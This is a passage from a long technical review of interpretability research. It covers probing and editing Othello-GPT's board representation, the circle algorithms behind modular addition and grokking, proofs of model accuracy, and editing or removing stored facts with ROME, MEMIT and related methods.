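Counting errors partly tests whether the edit was specific. An accidental change to a second square would have raised the count if it made a move legal or illegal, but would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Li and colleagues added a penalty for flipping other squares, but it did not clearly reduce the errors.

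### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler, linear representation by labelling each disc according to whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe reached 99.6 per cent accuracy with these labels, but never got above 75 per cent with black and white labels on the same network.

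The difference arises because a linear probe can add two numbers in any proportion but cannot multiply them. Let m be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then m × t, with +1 for black and −1 for white, so a linear probe cannot recover it even if it can read both m and t. The probe can still tell which squares are empty. About 53 per cent of squares were empty in Li and colleagues' data, so a probe that recognised all of those and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about 23.5 per cent of the time. Their linear probes on the random-game network were wrong 20 to 23 per cent of the time.

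The suspicion about the nonlinear probe was therefore partly right. The network had computed the state of the board, but the probe was probably converting "mine" and "yours" into colours.

The new labels also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated gradient steps with one addition at each layer, pushing the activations along the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty". Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the older method, and erasing one left 0.02, compared with 0.11. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026), overwriting the activations with an average from the ten nearest training examples, instead of pushing them along a probe's direction, never produced a successful edit in Othello.

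A person looking at a board would naturally describe the discs as black or white, but the network predicts moves for both sides, and the rule for a legal move is the same for each once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. A probe may fail only because the researcher has chosen the wrong variables. A researcher who had stopped at the failed linear probe would have reported that there was no simple direction to edit, when there was one for every square.

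*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests the relabelled result against a demanding baseline, which is how much of the board someone could predict by assuming that no disc ever changes colour. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92 per cent of the gap between that baseline and a perfect reading, so it detects the effects of captures as well as which squares have been played.

### A board assembled from many local rules

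A person would update the board after each move and use the updated board for the next one. Othello-GPT cannot do this for a whole game, because information passes through only eight layers before each prediction and a game can last 60 moves. It has to work out the current board from the list of moves in some other way.

Part of the answer is a large collection of narrow rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that earlier researchers had found in one of the first layers. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule applies to one corner of the board. It doesn't depend on who holds B4 and C4, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

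Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how active the neuron would be. In one of the later layers, trees of at most four questions predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. When they replaced such neurons with the outputs of the trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

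Singh and colleagues also tested whether the individual rules in the trees affect the network's predictions. A move to a given square can be legal because of a diagonal line of discs or because of a row. For each square they picked two such patterns, switched off the neurons whose trees responded to one of them, and measured the effect on the move's probability. Outside the sixteen central squares, the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of the positions where the targeted pattern made the move legal, and in 8 per cent of those where only the other pattern did. The rules do affect the predictions, but in about two thirds of the targeted cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability. The researchers infer that the network has other ways of predicting the move that they had not found.

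*Exploring How OthelloGPT Computes Its World Model* (Maar, 2025) identified circuits that carry changes of ownership across the board from one move to later ones, so not everything in the network fits the local pattern of one rule for one place. Nanda and colleagues also found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probe first reads the whole board correctly. They suggest that simpler shortcuts may be enough when few squares are empty. The network's internal board still affected its predictions in these positions, since editing it left an average of only 0.112 errors.

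### Whether there is one coherent board

Researchers who disagree about Othello-GPT often mean different things by a "world model". *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) uses the term for any internal representation that can be used to reconstruct the hidden state, which in Othello is the board. Othello-GPT has a world model by that definition, and Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report that seven other language models trained on Othello also learned the layout of the board. A stricter definition would require the network to treat two games that reach the same board as the same situation, whatever the task.

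In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the stricter definition. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network further on a few labelled games, and looked at its answers for other games. They repeated this with many sets of labels. If the network relied on the board, two games that reached the same board should get the same answer. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1 for this consistency, and one with no Othello training scored 0.71. The Othello-trained transformer was worse at giving different boards different answers, scoring 0.62 against the other's 0.84.

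This test concerns what a network learns most readily in a new task, so it doesn't contradict the editing results. A network could use the board to find legal moves and make little use of it for anything else. Vafa and colleagues' networks tended to group together different boards with the same legal moves. When they trained networks of another design to output the board, the boards often had wrong discs but allowed exactly the right legal moves. Li and colleagues' successful edits are compatible with this, because they too judged the edited board only by its legal moves.

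The training data also matters. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, recount an earlier finding that a network trained on tournament games could predict a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. When the earlier experimenters replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The version trained on random games did not have these faults, but Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves grows during the game and reaches 7.1 per cent at move 58.

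*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes tests of another group of game-playing models, using sequences of legal moves chosen to trick them into predicting illegal ones. The board that the probe read was more accurate than the models' predictions, which suggests only a limited causal link between the board and the predictions. Training a model and a board probe together also did almost nothing to make the model's moves more reliable. Correcting the board in such a model might therefore change its moves very little.

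### What an editor can assume

In the random-game version of Othello-GPT, an editor can safely treat the board as one object for the narrow purpose of changing a square to change the next predicted move. Singh and colleagues found no spare linear copy of the board that could defeat such an edit. After they deleted the probe's directions from the activations following one of the later layers, a newly trained probe did no better than chance. But a nonlinear copy may exist, and the edit has to cover enough layers to stop the network from restoring the old board. The directions for different squares may also not be independent. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, point out that separate probes don't account for the structure that squares and colours give the board.

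A lasting change to the rules would be much harder. Suppose an editor wanted Othello-GPT to play a variant in which diagonal lines no longer count. In an ordinary Othello program, one function might check all eight directions, and the editor would delete four of them. Othello-GPT has different neurons for different squares and patterns, so the editor would have to find the neurons that handle diagonals across the whole board. Some of those neurons also help with rows and columns, and Singh and colleagues' results suggest that many diagonal moves would remain likely even after the editor switched off every neuron identified. The edit would also have to stop diagonal captures from changing the colour of discs, or the network would apply the new rule to the wrong board.

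## A small network that adds: what a complete reading looks like

Researchers have explained only some of the rules that Othello-GPT uses. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) claimed to have explained the whole algorithm that a much smaller network uses.

The network does modular addition, which means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number called the modulus, and keeping the remainder. Hours on a 12-hour clock add in the same way, so three hours after 10 is 1. Nanda and colleagues used a modulus of 113, so every input and answer is a whole number from 0 to 112.

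Nanda and colleagues used a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. It reads a, b and an equals sign, then gives each possible answer a score. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible questions and tested it on the rest.

### From memorised answers to a general method

The network memorised the answers to its training questions within about 1,400 passes through them, but it did badly on questions it had not seen. Its accuracy on unseen questions stayed low for thousands of passes, then rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent at around 10,000 passes. Researchers call this late generalisation "grokking".

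Once Nanda and colleagues knew how the finished network adds, they tested copies saved earlier in training. They tested each copy with only the parts of its output that belong to the general method, and again with those parts removed. During the first 1,400 passes, removing them made little difference. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, removing them did more and more harm, so the network was increasingly relying on the general method even for questions it had memorised. The jump came only later, between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost its memorised answers.

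The cause seems to be weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The general method needs smaller weights than memorising answers does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the network never generalised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and reports that this account correctly predicted two variants of grokking.

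A developer who watched only the network's accuracy would have seen no sign for 8,000 passes that its internal method was changing. But Nanda and colleagues could build their measure of this change only after analysing the finished network, and it did not let them predict when accuracy would jump.

### Addition on a circle

The general method places the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle and adds their angles. It has three steps:

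1. The network turns a into the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, and does the same for b. The whole number k is the frequency, and it sets how many times the sequence 0, 1, 2, … winds around the circle.
2. The network multiplies these values together to get the sine and cosine of the combined angle. It relies on two identities from school trigonometry: cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
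3. The network gives each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The score is highest when c is the correct answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

For example, with a modulus of 5 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 72 degrees apart, so 3 lies at 216 degrees and 4 at 288. For 3 + 4, the products in the second step give a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59, which is the point at 144 degrees. This is the position of 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5.

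| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With a modulus of 113, neighbouring points are so close that a single frequency barely separates them. If k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the answers on either side score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985. A small error elsewhere in the network could erase that difference of about 0.0015. Changing k does not help, because 113 is prime and any other frequency only rearranges the same 113 points. With k = 14, for example, the next-highest scores belong to the answers 8 above and 8 below the correct one.

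The network solves this by adding the scores from several frequencies. The answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so its total is close to 0, while the correct answer's total is 2. The network Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the next-highest answer about 2.6.

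### Evidence from the weights, activations and ablations

The first sign of this method was in the weights. Nanda and colleagues split the weights that represent the input numbers into waves of different frequencies. Only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies were strongly present, and later parts of the network used 5 of those. The weights that turn the neurons' activations into scores lie almost entirely along 10 directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the 5 frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55 per cent of the total size of these weights.

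The activations fitted too. Nanda and colleagues measured the neurons' activity along the ten directions and found that the sines and cosines of the combined angle explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variation. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a single frequency.

They then used ablation to check that the network depends on these parts. The table gives the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of about 4.7.

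| Change to the network's computation | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Delete those ten directions | 5.27 |

Deleting the ten directions made the network worse than guessing at random, and deleting almost everything else made it slightly better. Four networks that started from different random weights gave similar results. Removing the important frequencies raised their loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the others cut it by 70 to 75 per cent.

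Nanda and colleagues could therefore tell from the reading which parts of the network they could delete. An editor could make the deletion permanent by building it into the weights that produce the scores. But this is a weak test of specificity, because the network only does addition and has no unrelated behaviour to damage. An editor also could not reuse the list of frequencies, since each of the other four networks had its own set of three or four.

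### Clocks and pizzas

The second step requires the network to multiply a number that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. Attention can do this because a head multiplies whatever it copies by a weight that depends on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained some networks with ordinary attention and others whose heads always gave both numbers equal weight. Both kinds learned to add perfectly modulo 59.

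Zhong and colleagues call the method with multiplication the clock. They concluded that the networks with fixed attention use a different method, which they call the pizza. A pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles, which gives their midpoint, inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, like toppings along a cut across a pizza. With a modulus of 5, the midpoint of 3 and 4 lies at 252 degrees, and the midpoint of 0 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, at 72 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 144 degrees, the position of 2, which is the sum of both pairs. The neurons can approximate the doubling with absolute values, which are easy to build from a rule that replaces negative numbers with zero.

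The pizza method works less well when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where its direction is hard to read. The pizza score is the clock score multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, where p is the modulus, so it depends on how far apart the two inputs are.

| Pair adding to 2 (modulus 5) | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
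|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.31 |

When Zhong and colleagues cut a fixed-attention network down to one circle, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula 75 per cent. They also compared a fixed-attention network with an ordinary-attention one. The two gave indistinguishable answers until all but the three main circles were removed from each. The ordinary-attention network then still answered every question correctly, but the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 91.4 per cent.

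Many networks followed neither method. Of the one-layer networks that learned to add perfectly, only 34 per cent arranged their inputs in clean circles, and the share was 6 to 12 per cent for networks with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how the rest add.

Later researchers have questioned whether the clock and the pizza are different. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that the clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variation in the complete scores of a supposed pizza network, while the pizza formula explained 86 per cent. Most of the network's neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This wave helps with the pairs that the pizza method handles badly, so the final scores look like a clock's.

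McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of one strategy. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the network, each neuron is active only for a group of candidate answers that lie close together on its circle. The groups from different frequencies overlap, and the correct answer is the one they have in common. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and this held in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention.

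In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to the neurons in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. A true clock would place all pairs of numbers with the same sum at the same point on the edge of a circle. In both networks, the pairs instead filled a disc, as in a pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

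This undermines the clock account of how attention combines the two numbers, but not the formula for the final scores, which McCracken and colleagues also use. There is therefore better support for deleting a frequency from the scores than for changing the attention heads based on the clock account, in which they multiply. Even when two networks share a strategy, the same edit may not be safe in both. Keeping only three circles harmed one of Zhong and colleagues' networks but not the other.

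### Turning a reading into a proof

The disputes came after Nanda and colleagues had described the network as fully reverse engineered, so a claim of completeness needs a stricter test. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed using the reading to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. Running a small network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but this takes a lot of computation and requires no understanding of how the network works. A good reading should allow a much shorter proof of a minimum close to the true accuracy.

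Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 networks they trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention head and no neurons. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to, so the network usually outputs the largest number. They wrote 102 kinds of proof, and the table gives averages for four of these kinds.

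| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's main paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the rule that attention grows with the number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace two parts with simple approximations | 2 million | 28.3% |

The guarantee weakens because a proof must cover the worst case. Gross and colleagues had to assume that each unexplained part takes whatever value would do the most damage, whereas an ordinary ablation would set it to zero or an average. Proofs of similar length gave better guarantees for networks that fitted the reading more closely, which supports using the guarantee to grade a reading. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this purpose because it favours explanations that are both accurate and simple.

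Small errors were the main obstacle to short proofs. The head's attention comes from multiplying several tables of weights, and a simple pattern describes each table with only a small error. Gross and colleagues didn't know how these errors combine, so they had to assume that they all add up in the same harmful direction. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. Similarly, a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs usually add up to around 10, but someone who knows only their sizes has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in a neural network.

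Yip and colleagues applied the method to modular addition. Earlier researchers knew the inputs and outputs of the neurons in a pizza network, but had checked the step between only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together estimate the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle, and the total area gives the doubled angle. From this they proved that the relative error of the estimate is at most 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. The actual error was 3 to 5 per cent. They attribute the gap to not fully understanding how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel.

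A tight proof would be excellent evidence that an edit is specific, because it would cover untested inputs. The proofs so far are too loose for that. If an editor can prove only that a network is at least 70 per cent accurate, when it is actually 99.9 per cent accurate, an edit could do a lot of damage without breaking the guarantee.

### Why it worked here, and what is known about larger networks

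Much of the evidence about the adding network depended on running it on every possible question. The waves in its scores become visible only when the results for all pairs of inputs are laid out in a grid. But anyone who can run every question can also check an edit on all of them, so this network can be edited safely without a reading. A reading would be most useful for language models, but they have far too many possible inputs to run them all.

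The task also made the network easier to interpret, because its mathematics was familiar enough for Nanda and colleagues to recognise the trigonometric identities. A single circuit performed the whole computation, and weight decay had removed most of the memorised answers that would have obscured it. Most neurons were tied to one frequency, so deleting one frequency had little effect on the others. Even so, the analysis took a great deal of manual effort, and McCracken and colleagues still list basic open questions, such as how many neurons each frequency needs.

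Part of the reading carries over to language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a circle stretched into a spiral. Changing the helix affected the models' addition and subtraction. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by a version of the clock method, but the later work on small networks is a reason to be cautious about that proposal. Their explanation also covers only one of the models' many skills, so we cannot tell from it what else an edit to the helix would disturb.

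Proofs have advanced less. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers still write them by hand, which is the main barrier to using them on larger models. The paper explores a way around this with crosscoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that can learn one dictionary of features for several layers at once. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has the more modest goal of proving that a finding about one input also holds for inputs close to it. Its method reached four layers in an artificial test network. The paper also used these guarantees to decide which parts to remove from a network with two attention heads and 1,218 weights, but whether the advantage of doing this extends to real models is still unknown.

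## Changing or removing one stored fact in a language model

A language model stores many unrelated facts, so changing one of them is a much harder test of specificity than editing a network that only adds numbers. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the place where a model recalls a fact and then rewrote the fact there. Their best-known edit makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Their project page shows that after a small change to its weights, GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, described the journey from Berlin as if the tower stood in Rome and suggested places in Rome when asked what was nearby.

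The researchers chose false statements because a model may have already partly learned a true one, which would make it hard to tell how much an edit added. The original model gives "Rome" a low probability, so if the model starts to output "Rome", the edit is the cause.

### Tracing where the model recalls a fact

The researchers' method for finding the fact, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

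1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about, so "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation continues as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carries information the answer depends on.

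Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 of those points.

The neurons in a layer form a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). In further runs, restoring the output of MLPs at the last token of the name brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of attention heads there brought back only 1.6. When the researchers froze the MLPs at their corrupted outputs, restoring the residual stream in the lowest layers now had almost no effect, which suggests that the model depends on the MLPs above those layers to get from the name to the fact.

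Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers add the model's stored information about the Eiffel Tower to the residual stream at the token "Tower". Attention heads in later layers then copy this information to the end of the sentence. *But is it really in Rome?*, a set of informal experiments with the method, points out that the model has not yet processed "is located in" at that point. The MLPs therefore have to supply several properties of the tower, and later components pick out the location.

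### Giving one key a new value

An MLP uses two tables of weights. The first determines how active each neuron is, and the second, W, turns those activations into the MLP's output. Meng and colleagues treat W as a key-value store. The key k is the pattern of neuron activity at the end of a subject's name, and the value Wk is what the MLP recalls about that subject. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), gives one key a new value:

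1. It finds the key for the Eiffel Tower, k\*, by averaging the neurons' activity over texts that end in the tower's name after various random openings.
2. It searches for an output, v\*, that would make the model say "Rome". The search uses gradient descent, the procedure behind ordinary training, but changes only this output and leaves the weights alone. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
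3. It replaces W with a new table, Ŵ, that turns k\* into v\*:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The difference v\* − Wk\* is the change the editor wants in the output for the Eiffel Tower. C, which the researchers estimated from a sample of Wikipedia, describes how the keys for other text are spread out. Multiplying by the inverse, C⁻¹, turns the edit away from directions common among other keys. The edit is "rank-one" because it shifts every output along a single direction, Λ, and only the size of the shift depends on the key.

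The formula is simpler if all keys have the same length and their entries are uncorrelated and equally variable. C is then a multiple of the identity matrix and cancels out. The MLP's output for a key k changes by the fraction (k\*·k)/(k\*·k\*) of the intended change, so if k overlaps the edited key k\* by half, its output changes by half the intended amount. In the table, the MLP's output consists of two invented numbers, one in favour of Paris and one in favour of Rome.

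| Subject | Overlap with the Eiffel Tower's key | Paris, Rome before | Paris, Rome after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Louvre | 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Colosseum | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

After the edit, the model outputs Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, but it no longer gives a clear answer for the Louvre's. In a real model, C⁻¹ reduces this kind of damage but cannot prevent all of it, because superposition makes many keys overlap.

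Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements they built for the purpose. The table gives results for single edits to GPT-J. Success is the share of edits after which the new answer is more likely than the true one. Generalisation is the same measure for reworded prompts. Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects, such as other buildings in Paris, for which the true answer is still more likely than the new one.

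| Method | Success | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Retraining one layer | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Retraining one layer, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| MEND, a second network that proposes weight changes | 97.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Only ROME did well on all three measures. Its success score is weak evidence by itself, because the method searches for an output that produces the new answer. The generalisation score is better evidence, since the search did not use the reworded prompts. ROME still lowered specificity by about 4 points. Fifteen volunteers compared its text with text from the limited retraining and found ROME's more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent, a side effect that the automatic measures had not shown.

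Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to make this edit, at the last token of the name and in the middle layers. They checked both choices by trying ROME at other tokens and layers of GPT-2 XL, and it worked best where the average trace had shown the largest effect.

### Ten thousand edits at once

ROME changes one fact at a time, and repeated use damages the model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found that ROME performed well on GPT-J for up to 10 edits but was getting worse by 32. Their method, MEMIT, inserts many facts at once and spreads each change across several layers. For GPT-J, they used causal tracing to choose layers 3 to 8.

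ROME forces one key to have exactly the new value. MEMIT accepts a compromise between all the new facts and the old ones. In each layer it adds this to the weights:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys for the new facts, R contains the desired changes to their values, and C₀ represents the old keys. With a larger C₀, MEMIT protects old facts better but inserts new ones less completely. It works through the layers in order and recalculates the keys at each one, because changing one layer alters the input to the next.

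The table shows GPT-J after 10,000 edits. Fluency here measures how varied the model's wording is, so it falls when the model repeats itself.

| Method | Success | Generalisation | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% | 622 |
| Retraining | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 294 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 590 |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 620 |

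ROME's scores match those of a model that chooses between the old and new answers at random. Retraining has the highest success score, but the retrained model can no longer write normal text. The success score doesn't measure this because it only compares the probabilities of two answers. MEMIT avoids both failures but loses about 10 points of specificity, and about 11 on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters.

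### Tracing does not show which layer to edit

ROME and MEMIT seemed to show that examining a model's internals helps people edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this link in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by tracing each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Many seemed to lie outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The researchers then used ROME to change each fact at nine layers. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact should be easier to change at the layers where its own trace is strong.

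Hase and colleagues did not find that edits worked better where a fact's trace was stronger. At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation between the strength of the trace and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the trace raised this to 94.8 per cent.

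These figures partly reflect ROME's high average score, which was above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. That left few failures for a trace to predict. But they repeated the comparison with MEMIT and two forms of retraining, and with other tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left more variation for the trace to explain, but the trace never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most clearly when they retrained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, a task that is almost a copy of causal tracing and has little practical use.

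One possible explanation is that an edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. If layer 17 contributes 3 units towards Paris, an edit to layer 6 that contributes 10 units towards Rome will outweigh it, even though layer 17's contribution still points to Paris. Hase and colleagues summarise the idea this way: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had suggested that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact, partly because an earlier study had found that transformers tolerate reordering of their layers. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that reordering can do great damage, and they leave the explanation open.

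Hase and colleagues also suggest that where the activations carry a fact during one run, which tracing shows, is a separate question from where a change to the weights will work best. The average trace still helped Meng and colleagues choose the last token of the name. Hase and colleagues studied only short English prompts and two fairly small models, so the result may not hold for other kinds of knowledge or larger models.

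### A successful edit is weak evidence for a reading

A successful edit is not always evidence that researchers found the right place in the model, although they often treat it as such. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives a counterexample involving truthfulness, which is a general tendency rather than a single fact. Wang and Veitch used Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

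An earlier team used probes to find 16 attention heads whose activity distinguished true answers from false ones. Steering those heads made the model more truthful, and Wang and Veitch confirmed that steering 16 random heads usually did almost nothing. This difference may not show that the 16 heads control truthfulness. The steering directions came from the same activations as the probes, so steering may work badly on heads where the probes work badly.

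Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best edit at each location by training the model to prefer true answers, while allowing changes only at the heads they had chosen. For comparison, they also trained it with changes allowed at every head. Editing the 16 selected heads worked about as well as editing every head, but editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five matched the results of editing every head, and the probes had done poorly on all five.

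If several unrelated heads work equally well, success at one of them does not show that the model stores truthfulness there. The location still matters somewhat, since 19 of the 24 heads worked less well. The fuller training was restricted to a simple kind of change to the attention heads' output weights, so unrestricted retraining might do better.

The edits to Othello-GPT were better evidence for an interpretation of the model's internals than Wang and Veitch's edits, because the researchers changed only the model's representation of the board and did not specify the new moves. Wang and Veitch trained their edits directly to produce the desired answers. ROME is between the two, because it searches for a layer output that makes the model produce "Rome" but does not train the model to describe a journey there from Berlin.

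### Editing where the model looks the fact up

Hase and colleagues tested causal tracing, and a better reading might still be useful. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that causal tracing gives too much weight to components that turn a fact into an answer. An edit there can stop the model from stating the fact in one format while leaving the fact available in others. They looked instead for the MLPs that retrieve the fact in the first place. (Parameter decomposition, which splits the weights themselves into separate mechanisms, is another way to search for these.)

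For facts about athletes, the researchers trained probes at every layer to predict the athlete's sport. They picked the layers where the probes' accuracy rises sharply, because that is where the sport is entering the residual stream. These probes need a small set of possible answers, so the researchers used a different method for CounterFact. They first found the components that directly affect the score of the final answer, and then the MLPs that contribute most through those components.

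The researchers retrained only the MLPs they had found, using the new answers, other facts that should stay the same, and ordinary text. They also retrained the components selected by causal tracing, random components, and the whole model on the same data. In most cases, the local edits could change the same number of weights. The results are averages over three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each.

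The edits differed most in a test where the researchers changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes:

| Test after editing | Fact-lookup MLPs | Causal tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the new sport in a multiple-choice question | More than 40% better than any other choice of components | Little transfer to this format |
| Original sports recovered by retraining | About 20% | Up to 63% |
| Original sport readable by probes in early layers | Least of all the methods | Almost 100% at its peak |

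In the retraining test, the researchers taught the edited model the true sports of half the athletes and then asked it about the other half. If the edit had removed the facts, the model should have been unable to answer. After the causal-tracing edits, the model got many of the answers right, which means that much of the original knowledge must have remained. This fits the explanation that an edit can override a fact without removing it.

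The advantage varied by task. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball player to golf, most methods did about equally well. The retraining test was informative only for the smaller groups of athletes, because on the other tasks the models relearned either too easily or not at all. On CounterFact, the lookup edits held up best in multiple-choice questions and had slightly fewer side effects on similar facts.

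These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues confirm that editing the components selected by causal tracing is often no better than retraining the whole model. Wang and Veitch's objection does not apply in the same way, because Guo and colleagues compared their MLPs with random ones, which did worse. Interpreting how the model retrieves a fact seems to help mainly by making the edit hold in other formats and under retraining, so checking only the original prompt would miss most of the benefit.

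### Implied facts and repeated edits

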